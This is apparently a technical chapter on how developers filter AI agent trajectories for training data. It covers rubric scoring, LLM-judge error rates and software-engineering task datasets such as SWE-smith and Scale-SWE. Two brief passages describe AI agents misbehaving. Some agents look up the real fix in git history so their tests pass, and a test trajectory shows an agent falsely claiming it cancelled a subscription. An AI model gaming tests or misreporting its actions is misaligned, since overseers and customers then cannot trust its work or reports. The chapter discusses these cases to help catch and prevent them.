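A rubric replaces one broad question with several specific ones. Kimi K2's developers gave each task its own rubric. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to write rubrics, though for a benchmark rather than for training data. Its tasks come from agent skills, which are written instructions for a type of work. An agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without it, and another agent drafts criteria from the differences between the two attempts. Two human experts then split compound criteria into single pass-or-fail items, remove those about superficial formatting, and reword the vague ones. Some items concern the finished work, and others concern how the agent did it.

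If $r_i$ is 1 when the attempt passes item $i$ and 0 when it fails, a rubric with $k$ items gives two possible scores:

$$S_{\text{loose}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad S_{\text{strict}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} r_i.$$

Suppose the rubric for Mara's task has five items: the headphones are cancelled, the lamp is still on order, the agent checked the shipping status first, it stated the refund, and it promised nothing else. An attempt that cancels both orders can pass four of the five. Its loose score is 0.8 and its strict score is 0, so a pipeline that keeps attempts with loose scores above 0.75 would train on it. Li and colleagues found a wide gap between the two scores in the eight agents they tested, which passed between 70.0% and 85.7% of individual items but met every item on only 12.6% to 40.9% of tasks.

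Strict scoring, which requires a trajectory to pass every rubric item, can reject good trajectories when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails each item 3% of the time, and these errors are independent, a perfect trajectory passes a ten-item rubric with probability $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$. A longer rubric can catch more faults, but it also rejects more good trajectories.

### How much bad data a filter leaves

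Three quantities determine how good the filtered data is. The base rate $g$ is the share of trajectories that are good before filtering. The hit rate $h$ is the share of good trajectories that the judge accepts, and the false-acceptance rate $f$ is the share of bad ones that it accepts. Out of $N$ trajectories, the judge accepts $Ngh$ good ones and $N(1-g)f$ bad ones, so the share of good data in the kept set is

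$$q = \frac{gh}{gh + (1-g)f}.$$

Dividing the good part by the bad part gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{g}{1-g} \cdot \frac{h}{f}.$$

Filtering with the judge multiplies the ratio of good to bad trajectories by $h/f$, where $h$ is the hit rate (the share of good trajectories it accepts) and $f$ is the false-acceptance rate (the share of bad ones it accepts). With a hit rate of 95% and a false-acceptance rate of 25%, this factor is 3.8. Raising the hit rate to 100% only increases the factor to 4, while lowering the false-acceptance rate to 5% instead increases it to 19.

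Studies most often report a judge's agreement with human labels, which can hide a high false-acceptance rate. Agreement equals $gh + (1-g)(1-f)$, where $g$ is the fraction of trajectories that are good, $h$ is the fraction of good trajectories the judge accepts, and $f$ is the fraction of bad trajectories it accepts. If 90% of the trajectories are good, a judge that accepts everything filters out nothing but still agrees with the human labels 90% of the time.

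### SimSAT's audit

Lee and colleagues had human annotators recheck 100 trajectories that SimSAT's judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. The annotators overturned 8 acceptances and 2 rejections. Agreement was therefore 95%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Half of the audited trajectories were rejections. In the full Python run, however, the judge accepted 6,265 of 8,020 completed attempts, or 78%. Applying the audit's error rates to the full run gives these estimates:

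| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5,764 | 35 | 5,799 |
| Bad | 501 | 1,720 | 2,221 |
| Total | 6,265 | 1,755 | 8,020 |

The judge accepted $5{,}764/5{,}799 \approx 99\%$ of the good trajectories (the hit rate) and $501/2{,}221 \approx 23\%$ of the bad ones (the false-acceptance rate). It was still worth using, because bad trajectories make up 8% of the kept set and would have made up 28% without it. Calculating the false-acceptance rate directly from the 200 audited trajectories gives $8/106 \approx 7.5\%$, a third of the weighted estimate, because rejected trajectories are overrepresented in that sample. Reweighting lowers the agreement only slightly, from 95% to 93%.

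These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- **The annotators were right.** They used the judge's own criteria, so a fault that the criteria don't cover counts as good work for both.
- **The audit represents the Python run.** Lee and colleagues don't say how they divided the sample between the two formats, but the criteria they cite are those for the Python version.
- **The sample was large enough.** Eight errors in 100 are compatible with a true share of 4% to 15%. The false-acceptance rate could then be anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

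The same judge would do worse on harder tasks, even if its two error rates stayed the same.

| Good before filtering | Good after filtering |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 72% (the Python run) | 92% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 10% | 33% |

Repeated attempts make this problem worse. Suppose the teacher can't do a task, tries it four times, and the judge wrongly accepts each failure with probability 0.23. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one failure is $1 - 0.77^4 \approx 65\%$. Developers use repeated attempts to keep hard tasks in the data, but with such a judge, many of those tasks would have wrong solutions.

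### Estimating the true share of good data

A judge's acceptance rate $a$ differs from the share of good trajectories because it includes both kinds of error:

$$a = gh + (1-g)f.$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$g = \frac{a-f}{h-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, write it for defects instead. With $p_{\text{app}}$ for the share of items the judge flags, $s_e$ for the share of real defects it flags, and $s_p$ for the share of good items it passes, the true defect rate is

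$$\hat\pi = \frac{p_{\text{app}} + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}.$$

The two forms are equivalent, since $p_{\text{app}} = 1-a$, $s_e = 1-f$, $s_p = h$ and $\hat\pi = 1-g$.

In SimSAT's other run, where the agent made one call per step, the judge accepted 67.9% of completed attempts. If its error rates were the same as in the Python run, the true share of good attempts would be

$$g = \frac{0.679-0.226}{0.994-0.226} \approx 0.59.$$

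About 14% of that run's kept set would then be bad, compared with 8% for the Python run. The assumption may not hold, because the judge used a different prompt for this format and the agent made different mistakes in it. Auditing the two formats separately would show whether it does.

The correction fails if a judge accepts good and bad trajectories equally often, because then $h - f = 0$. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a judge catches 20% of defects, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of items, the true defect rate is 50%. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less regardless of how many defects there are.

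### Matched clean and faulty trajectories

Estimating the false-acceptance rate usually requires human labels, which can also be wrong. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids this by building trajectories whose faults are known exactly. A script follows a written procedure for an invented customer-support desk with seven tools. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, and then issues a refund or escalates the case. A program then changes one step of a correct run and repeats the calls, so every faulty trajectory has a correct original.

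The test set has 100 clean trajectories and 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults don't change the agent's reply: repeating the order lookup instead of reading the policy, asking for the policy on an invented product, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding the wrong amount. The other two, stopping early and adding an invented promise, do change it.

Mohammadi's main measure is the share of faulty trajectories a judge rejects minus the share of their clean originals it rejects. A judge that can't tell them apart scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

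| Judge | Faulty accepted | Clean accepted | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 33.3% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 14B model, reads only the request and reply | 38.7% | 67% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 14.3% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Majority of three such checks | 15.7% | 99% | 0.81 |
| 8B model, checks every step | 1.0% | 0% | −0.01 |

The 8B model had the lowest false-acceptance rate, but it rejected 397 of the 400 trajectories, including all the clean ones. A developer therefore needs to know the false-rejection rate as well.

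The judge that read only the reply could not detect the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, because its prompt was identical for the faulty version and the clean original. It rejected between 34% and 76% of the faulty versions, depending on the fault, and rejected the clean originals just as often. When Mohammadi reran the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the range fell to 20–26%, and the paired difference between faulty and clean versions was still zero. An ordinary detection rate, which counts only the faulty versions, would have made the judge look much worse in the rerun, although its ability to detect these faults had not changed.

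The judge that checked every step rejected all 200 of these trajectories and none of the clean ones. It was much worse at catching invented promises. In one trajectory, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and accepted the trajectory with 92% confidence. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them in all 8 trajectories where it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 trajectories. Training a student model on the accepted data would train it to make such promises.

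The test covers one kind of task and two small models, and real agents' failures are less clear-cut than the artificial ones. Mohammadi also ran the 14B model as the agent in 60 episodes. The fixed rules marked 13 of them as faulty, all because the agent stopped too early. A step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 artificial early stops.

### A rubric without the right criteria

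A judge can detect a fault and still pass the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand and the automated system that was supposed to catch its bad conversations. The test conversations were generated and had five to nine customer turns. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the system had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the system had not marked any of the conversations as failed.

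Much of the low detection rate in *Catching One in Five* comes from the system's design rather than the judge's ability to recognize problems. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers eventually confirmed fell under none of these criteria, including errors in tracking the cart and orders placed without a clear confirmation. The final pass-or-fail decision also ignored the judge's scores and depended only on whether the agent crashed, failed to respond or broke a fixed rule.

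The judge added an optional free-text note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation. The judge had recorded 113 of those problems under brand voice, and none of the notes affected the final decision.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing criteria and rejecting conversations that don't meet them. They haven't tested this, and doing so could discard many good conversations. When two annotators labeled 80 conversations from the same project, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Even the higher figure is 19%, far below the 57% of conversations in which the judge flagged a possible bug. People miss defects too, but many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms.

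Some faults can't be seen in any single turn. In one conversation, the customer asks the price of a flat white, then about its caffeine and strength, and finally says "just confirm my order." To tell whether the agent confirms the right order, the judge has to connect this message with a proposal made three turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues rate the system's detection of such faults as close to zero, and its detection of faults like a reply in the wrong language as moderate.

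### AgentRewardBench and judges with tools

Judges also accept many failed trajectories from real agents. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories by agents on five web benchmarks. Experts recorded whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. Of the 12 judges tested, none was best on every benchmark, and none had a precision above 70%. Precision is the $q$ of the filtering formula, so at least 30% of the trajectories that each judge accepted as successful were failures. Precision was low partly because of the low base rate, since web agents of that time failed most of these tasks. The judges are also older models.

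*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge does better when it can inspect the environment. The benchmark has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the search tasks, the judge can open web pages. For the other tasks, a program repeats the agent's actions, and the judge can then use tools to examine the result.

Tools raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can make up for not having them. The separate error rates show that tools did less to keep out bad data than the F1 scores suggest.

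| Tasks | GPT-5-mini, false acceptances (without → with tools) | DeepSeek-V3.2, false acceptances | DeepSeek-V3.2, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 39.8% → 17.7% | 44.3% → 40.6% | 69.8% → 82.6% |
| Deep search | 39.3% → 37.0% | 20.6% → 36.1% | 50.7% → 82.6% |
| Files | 42.3% → 38.0% | 49.8% → 49.3% | 69.5% → 91.4% |
| Databases | 45.9% → 34.6% | 69.8% → 56.6% | 88.7% → 93.6% |
| Presentations | 14.3% → 15.9% | 11.1% → 11.1% | 46.0% → 79.4% |
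| Text documents | 38.9% → 27.8% | 38.9% → 27.8% | 75.0% → 83.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 36.8% → 8.8% | 33.3% → 19.3% | 71.9% → 79.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 improved mainly by accepting more successful trajectories. On deep search tasks, which need several linked lookups, it also accepted many more failures than before. Even with tools, it accepted 57% of failures on database tasks. It accepted successes there only about 1.7 times as often as failures ($h/f$), so a dataset that was half bad before filtering would be 38% bad afterwards. The rates for office tasks are less certain because each type has only 24 to 42 trajectories.

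A judge with access to the state can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each outside. The judge found the remaining copies and worked out the correct reading of the instruction, but still accepted the attempt because the agent's reading seemed defensible. On file tasks, about 56% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading a tool's output and 37% from bad reasoning about correct evidence. More interaction with the environment improved the scores, but longer reasoning did not consistently help.

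Existing scripts supplied the correct labels for these file and database tasks. A developer who has such a script can use it as the filter instead of a judge.

### Studies with high agreement

Other studies from 2026 report judges that come close to human performance. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals. People labeled which subgoal each step of an agent's work was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal. A second human annotator matched the labels 95.6% of the time.

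A likely reason this result is so much better than the others is that its questions were more detailed. A question about whether the agent exported a particular file indicates what evidence to look for. If the question is only whether anything went wrong, the judge also has to identify the possible faults, and it may not check a promise in the last sentence. Trajectory length doesn't explain the difference, because some trajectories in *OSWorld-Pro* have hundreds of steps, while Mohammadi's clean trajectories have six.

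The choice of trajectories matters as well. For its file and database tasks, *AJ-Bench* kept up to three successes and three failures per task, so a judge couldn't score well by accepting nearly everything. SimSAT's audit instead balanced its sample by the judge's verdicts, which obscured how many of the trajectories the judge accepted were bad. GPT-5.6 Sol is also newer than most of the judges in *AJ-Bench*, which date from 2025. No study changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

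The high agreement in *OSWorld-Pro* also doesn't extend to whether a subgoal was feasible. On that question, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.9 and people scored 91.6, on a measure that gives both answers equal weight. The model called 5.1% of subgoals infeasible, compared with 15.3% for people, and more reasoning made it less likely to call a subgoal infeasible. This would be a serious weakness in a filter for trajectories where the agent is right to report that a task can't be done. If Mara's headphones had already shipped, such a judge might reject a trajectory in which the agent refused to cancel the order.

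### When two judges agree

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline that teaches agents to give helper agents only the tools and files they need. GLM-5.2 judged 4,413 trajectories and accepted 2,871, or 65%. To test whether the choice of judge matters, GPT-6 Sol judged a random 100 of them by the same criteria and agreed with GLM-5.2 on 91. This is good evidence that the choice made little difference, but it doesn't measure how often either judge was right.

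Two judges can agree often and still both accept many bad trajectories, as an invented example with the same agreement and acceptance rate shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 trajectories are good. GLM-5.2 accepts all the good ones and 15 bad ones. GPT-6 Sol accepts the same 65 and another 9 bad ones. They agree on 91 trajectories, but 15 of the 65 that GLM-5.2 accepted are bad, or 23%. Its false-acceptance rate is 30%, because it accepted 15 of the 50 bad trajectories.

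At least one judge was wrong in each of the 9 disagreements, so their average error rate is at least 4.5%. Their agreement sets no useful upper limit on that rate, because both can accept the same bad trajectory for the same reason. The two human annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study illustrate this. They agreed on 90% of 80 conversations, mostly because neither found a defect, but they agreed on only 8 of the 16 conversations in which at least one did.

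The filter in *From Procedures to Permissions* appears to help, because students trained on randomly selected trajectories did worse. This is stronger evidence for the judge than its agreement with another model, but it shows only that the filter was better than random selection.

### Majority votes

If a judge makes independent errors and accepts 30% of bad trajectories, a majority vote over three attempts would accept

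$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 22\%.$$

But a model asked the same question three times tends to make the same mistake. In Mohammadi's test, majority voting tripled the cost and produced no measurable gain. The three-vote judge missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and all three votes were wrong in 32 of those cases.

Rejecting a trajectory when any of the three votes is to reject it raised the share of invented promises caught from 16% to 36%, while the share of clean trajectories rejected rose only from 1% to 2%. Mohammadi chose this rule after seeing the votes, so it needs a test on new data. It still suits a training filter, because losing a few good trajectories usually matters less than keeping bad ones.

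Each SimSAT trajectory costs 54 cents, of which 24 cents is for three judge calls. Lee and colleagues don't compare the majority vote of the three calls with a single call, and the estimated 23% false-acceptance rate already includes the benefit of voting.

### Judges from another model family

Language models can favor their own output, so developers often choose a judge from a different family than the teacher. SimSAT has Gemini judge GLM's work, yet about 8% of its kept data is bad. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, GLM-5.2 served as both teacher and judge, and GPT-6 Sol mostly agreed with its judgments. This suggests that GLM-5.2 didn't favor its own work much more than GPT-6 Sol did. None of these studies tested for this bias directly, which would require comparing judges from the teacher's family with outside judges on trajectories with known faults.

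Switching judges also can't make up for missing evidence or missing criteria. Any model that reads only the request and reply will miss a skipped eligibility check, and the coffee brand's three criteria leave no proper place to record a wrong cart, whichever model applies them.

### Checking every step

Stepwise judging has the clearest support. It shows the judge every step and tells it to check each one, and Mohammadi tested these two parts separately. On the four faults that don't change the reply, the paired difference was 0 when the judge saw only the reply, whatever its instructions. It was 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, and 1.00 when it was told to check each step as well. The judge did not reliably catch invented promises under either instruction, so a pipeline may need a separate comparison of the final reply with the tool results, which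 Mohammadi did not test.

Stepwise judging can be inexpensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that judging their benchmark costs about $250 in total with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and $15 with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was nearly as accurate as Sol at judging whether the agent completed a subgoal (91.2% against 94.1%), but much worse at judging whether a step made progress (a score of 52.8 against 74.7). The smaller model therefore makes most sense for a filter that only checks what the agent finished.

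## Trajectories for software engineering

Software tasks often don't need a judge to stand in for a missing check, because other people have already written one. A repository holds a project's code and its history, and an agent can edit and run that code. Many repositories also contain unit tests, which are short programs that call part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A developer who copies such a repository gets both an executable environment and a verifier.

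The history also supplies tasks. Programmers propose changes as pull requests, often in response to an issue, which is a written bug report or request. SWE-bench, the collection from which SWE-bench Verified was selected, gives the agent an issue and the code as it was before the real fix. It then checks the agent's work with two groups of tests: fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change, and pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and must still do so. This amounts to SynthAPI's double test, with a real programmer's fix as the reference solution.

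### SWE-smith: one environment, many bugs

SWE-bench's method is laborious because old versions of a project need different installations, and only 2,294 of 93,139 pull requests became tasks. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) instead installs one version of each project first, then introduces bugs into it in many ways.

They started with the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and removed the less popular ones and the 12 projects in SWE-bench. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet installed each remaining project and ran its tests. A person then reviewed the installation and checked that more than 80% of the tests passed. This produced 128 repositories for about 20 hours of human work. Four methods supplied the bugs:

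1. **Model rewriting:** A model either inserts a subtle bug into a function, or sees only the function's header and description and writes it again from scratch. The second version produces a bug only if the model makes a mistake.
2. **Procedural edits:** A program applies one of 13 fixed changes, such as deleting a loop or swapping the two branches of a condition.
3. **Combination:** A program merges several bugs from the same file or from neighboring files.
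4. **Reversal of pull requests:** A model undoes an old change in the current code. Simply reversing the edits usually failed, because the surrounding code had moved.

Code then ran the project's tests on each candidate and kept those that broke at least one passing test.

| Method | Candidates | Kept | Yield | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inserts a bug | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38 cents |
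| Model writes the function again | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93 cents |
| Procedural edits | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40.2% | 0 |
| Combination | 10,416 | 10,092 | 96.9% | 0 |
| Reversal of pull requests | 6,934 | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53 cents |
| Total | 100,074 | 50,137 | 50.1% | – |

A candidate fails if no test covers the changed code or if the model has written a working function, so a low yield here doesn't mean the model did poor work.

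The whole collection cost $1,360 to build, but that covers issue text for only 10,000 bugs and excludes the teacher's attempts. It takes up only 295 gigabytes because all bugs in a project share one Docker image, a packaged copy of the project with everything it needs to run. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate image for each task would need 50 to 150 terabytes.

Creating tasks from Flask, a web framework, took much less labor for SWE-smith than for SWE-bench. SWE-bench got 11 tasks from Flask's 2,434 pull requests after about 38 hours of work. For SWE-smith, a person spent ten minutes on the installation, and a model then produced 267 working bugs for $2.47.

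### One bug from creation to training data

Suppose that the software behind Mara's shop is in the collection and contains this function, which returns one page of a customer's orders:

```python
def page(orders, number, size):
    start = (number - 1) * size
    return orders[start:start + size]
```

A model asked to introduce a subtle bug changes the second line to `start = number * size`, so page 1 begins with the eleventh order. The pipeline runs the project's tests, which all use a customer with 25 orders, shown ten per page.

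| Test | Original code | Code with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1 starts with the first order | Passes | Fails |
| Page 3 has five orders | Passes | Fails |
| Page 4 is empty | Passes | Passes |

The bug breaks two tests, so the pipeline keeps it. Those two become the fail-to-pass tests, and the third becomes a pass-to-pass test. Another model receives the edit, one failing test and the test output, and writes an issue: "The first page of my order history skips ten orders." The model adds a few lines of code that reproduce the problem but, under the rules in its prompt, can't explain the cause. The prompt also includes a real issue from SWE-bench Verified as a style example, which could give student models a small advantage on that benchmark.

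The teacher searches the code for the function, runs a script that reproduces the bug, restores `(number - 1)`, runs the script again and submits the fix. All three tests pass, so the pipeline adds the trajectory to the training data. If the teacher had made the function return the first ten orders for every page, the test for page 3 would still fail, and the pipeline would discard the attempt.

### What the student learned

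Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main teacher, succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks. Yang and colleagues kept at most three trajectories per task, because tasks that the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 trajectories raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a record for open-weight models in April 2025. Removing trajectories that failed the tests contributed to the gain, since students trained on the same number of unfiltered trajectories did worse.

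Experiments compared the kinds of bug by training a 7-billion-parameter student on 507 trajectories of each. The student scored 9.2% with reversed pull requests, 8.8% with functions written from scratch and 8.6% with procedural edits, differences too small to rank the three. Only the bugs that a model inserted on request were clearly less useful, at 5.7%.

Issues written by a model worked about as well as real ones (7.7% against 7.8%). When the issue contained a failing test instead, the score was 7.3%, and the student tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 tasks, compared with 379. This is a concern for SWE-smith as a whole. Its failing tests stay in the repository, where the teacher can find and run them, whereas SWE-bench hides its tests.

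The training helped only a little with other programming languages. On 300 tasks in nine of them, the 32B student solved 8.4%, up from 6.5% before training. It sometimes wrote Python-like code in non-Python files.

### Mining real pull requests

Other projects automated SWE-bench's approach. SWE-Gym collected 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories in 2024, and SWE-rebench reached about 7,500 tasks in 2025. Their successors are much larger. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to work out the installation once per repository, then reuses it for the repository's other tasks. Three judges must then all agree that the issue is clear enough to act on. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) runs the code before and after each change and keeps the change only if it improves the test results and breaks nothing.

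*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in filling in missing parts of tasks, using models to write much of each task around a real bug. In its pipeline, Scale-SWE, one agent installs the project, another writes tests, and a third writes the issue from the real change and the tests.

| Dataset | Starting point | Tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 100,074 artificial bugs | 50,137 | 50.1% |
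| SWE-Next | 102,582 pairs of code versions | 2,308 | 2.2% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | About 580,000 filtered pull requests | 32,079 | 5.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 | 1.7% |

Mining therefore discards far more candidates, although the mined datasets' starting points differ too much to rank them. It also covers many more repositories. Scale-SWE's tasks come from 5,200 repositories, and *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes 45,320 environments from more than 12,800. Laboratories can also combine mining with synthesis, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks built from mined pull requests and synthetic bugs.

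Zhao and colleagues compared three datasets with the same teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same student, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Tasks | Repositories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (real) | 11 | 54.8% |
| SWE-smith (mostly synthetic) | 128 | 54.6% |
| Scale-SWE (real) | 5,200 | 64.0% |

Scale-SWE concludes that real data is inherently more effective than synthetic data. SWE-Gym's score partly supports this, because it matched a dataset twenty times its size. But SWE-Gym's data is also real, and it scored nine points lower than Scale-SWE, so the number of repositories or trajectories probably explains much of Scale-SWE's lead. SWE-smith's score is 14 points higher in this comparison than in the original experiment because the teacher and student models are newer.

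### CoderForge-Preview and the state of open data

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) takes all its tasks from existing datasets: 37,221 from SWE-smith, 9,764 from SWE-rebench and 4,216 from R2E-Gym, which creates bugs by undoing real code changes. Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted each task four or eight times. Together AI reports that this produced 258,134 trajectories, of which 155,144 passed the tests, at a cost of $130,000. That is about 50 cents per attempt and 84 cents per success.

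Together AI reports that Qwen3-32B scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on the successful trajectories, and ranks this first among open-data models with up to 32 billion parameters. But two weeks earlier, Zhao and colleagues had reported their 64.0% score for a model with 30 billion parameters.

The two projects also used different methods to avoid overlap with the benchmark. Together AI removed tasks that shared issue text or a repository version with a benchmark task, while Zhao and colleagues removed every repository that appears in the benchmark. Familiarity with a repository may improve a model's score. When Yang and colleagues trained their 32B student on 700 extra trajectories from SymPy, a mathematics library, its score on later SymPy tasks rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, but there were only 22 tasks, so it solved about two more.

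Open-data models have gone from 40% to between 54% and 64% on SWE-bench Verified in under a year. The low end is OpenThoughts-Agent, whose best single source of tasks was SWE-smith. Zhao and colleagues list 80.0% for GPT-5.2, a proprietary model from December 2025. These scores come from different harnesses, and Together AI acknowledges a debate about how much the benchmark still measures. Together AI also notes that its own trajectories all use one harness, mostly fix bugs, and contain no user messages after the first.

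### Chains of related changes

Features often take several pull requests. In the shop, the first might split the order history into pages, the second fix an empty last page, and the third let customers choose the page size. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) turns such sequences into single long tasks. It links up to five pull requests that cite one another, and a model writes a request for each without revealing the implementation.

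The agent has to live with its earlier work. At stage $t$ it starts from

$$S_t = B_t \oplus \Delta_{t-1},$$

where $B_t$ is the project's code for that stage, $\Delta_{t-1}$ is the agent's own set of changes so far, and $\oplus$ means applying those changes to the code. If the agent's paging function has a fault, it meets that fault again when it adds the choice of page size.

The resulting 239 trajectories average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. GLM-4.6 generated them and was then trained on them, without a stronger teacher model.

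| Training of GLM-4.6 | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon (long tool-use tasks) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 60.8% | 15.7% | 44.1% |
| SWE-smith | 66,000 | 40.4% | 9.3% | 37.3% |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 16.6% | 12.0% | 31.5% |
| Neighbors in time | 600 | 61.6% | 21.3% | 42.5% |
| Linked chains | 239 | 63.2% | 23.1% | 47.5% |

The paper attributes the difference to the links between changes. But SWE-smith's trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and imitating it may have made GLM-4.6 worse regardless of the tasks. Missing links also don't convincingly explain a drop as large as the one to 16.6%, because SWE-bench Verified tests single pull requests. Training on the chains improved three smaller Qwen models by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on average.

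The project also gives up the main advantage of code, because its filter doesn't run tests. Instead, GLM-4.6 compares each patch (a set of code changes) with the real one and accepts it if it scores 0.8 or more, after up to three rounds of feedback. This kind of judge can reject a correct fix that looks different from the real patch, or accept a wrong one that looks similar.

### What the tests miss

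Tests only check the cases somebody thought of. Suppose the teacher fixes the paging function but also replaces `size` with 10 throughout. The three tests still pass because they all use ten orders per page, and the student trains on a fix that fails for any other page size. The median Scale-SWE task has 68 tests of existing behavior but only two of the fix, so the filter is better at catching regressions than incomplete fixes.

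Four doctoral students audited 100 Scale-SWE tasks and found the environment, tests and issue all valid in 94. At that rate, about 6,000 of the 100,000 tasks would be faulty. The audit doesn't show what share of accepted fixes are wrong. Measuring that would require people to review the fixes, as annotators did with SimSAT's trajectories.

Tests can also reject correct code. If a test calls a new function by the name the original programmer chose, an agent that picks another name fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore make sure the issue includes any names the tests require, and Badertdinov and colleagues supply those names separately.

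Some tests give different results on the same code. Badertdinov and colleagues run each task three times and drop it if any result changes. That catches the worst cases, but a test that fails at random 10% of the time gives three identical results with probability

$$0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73,$$

so it usually stays. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns of a cruder fault, in which a pipeline looks only at a command's exit code or its log and accepts an environment that never ran the intended tests. Requiring a named test to change from failing to passing guards against this.

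### Solutions in the history

When a mined task starts from the code before a real fix, the agent can look up that fix with a command such as `git log` if the repository still stores later versions. The tests pass, but a student model trained on the trajectory learns to search for answers instead of finding the bug. The agent can also look up the answer to an artificial bug if it has access to the file's previous version.

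*SWE-Master* (2026) disables `git log` and `git show`. Zhao and colleagues delete the later history, along with the tags, remote links and internal files that could lead back to it. Deletion is safer, because other Git commands can also display that history. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often agents had looked at it, so the damage to datasets built without such precautions is hard to estimate.

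### Whether synthetic bugs are easier or less varied

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) measured how often strong models solved bugs from different sources. It also tested two methods of its own for creating bugs, in which an agent either breaks the code on purpose or breaks existing tests by accident while trying to add a feature.

| Source of the bugs | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | Solved by GPT-5 | Files changed |
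|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real) | 70.8% | – | 1.2 |
| R2E-Gym (real changes undone) | 63.5% | 68.7% | 2.6 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 1.2 |
| Agent breaks the code on purpose | 54.6% | 67.8% | 1.3 |
| Agent adds a feature | 41.4% | 53.4% | 4.2 |

SWE-smith's bugs were easier than R2E-Gym's, especially for GPT-5, but harder for Claude than the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Together AI's teacher model solved almost the same share of SWE-smith and SWE-rebench tasks on the first attempt (58.8% and 57.5%). Synthetic bugs in general are therefore not clearly easier than real ones.

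The difficulty of a synthetic task varies with the method used to create the bug. SWE-smith trained a model to rate difficulty from 1 to 9. Bugs that a language model was asked to insert averaged 3.3 and procedural edits 3.6, compared with 4.0 for SWE-bench Verified, 4.9 for reversed pull requests and 5.7 for combinations of bugs. The two easiest methods supplied two thirds of SWE-smith's tasks. This may not be a serious fault, because four student models, each trained on 500 trajectories from a different difficulty level, scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no trend.

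The evidence that the bugs lack variety is stronger. Sonwane and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found that SWE-smith leans heavily towards logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and has fewer of the mismatches between components that are common in large projects. These findings are not fully independent, because both teams used language models to classify the bugs and Zhao and colleagues reused the categories from Sonwane and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also noticed that most bugs inserted on request simply mixed up variables.

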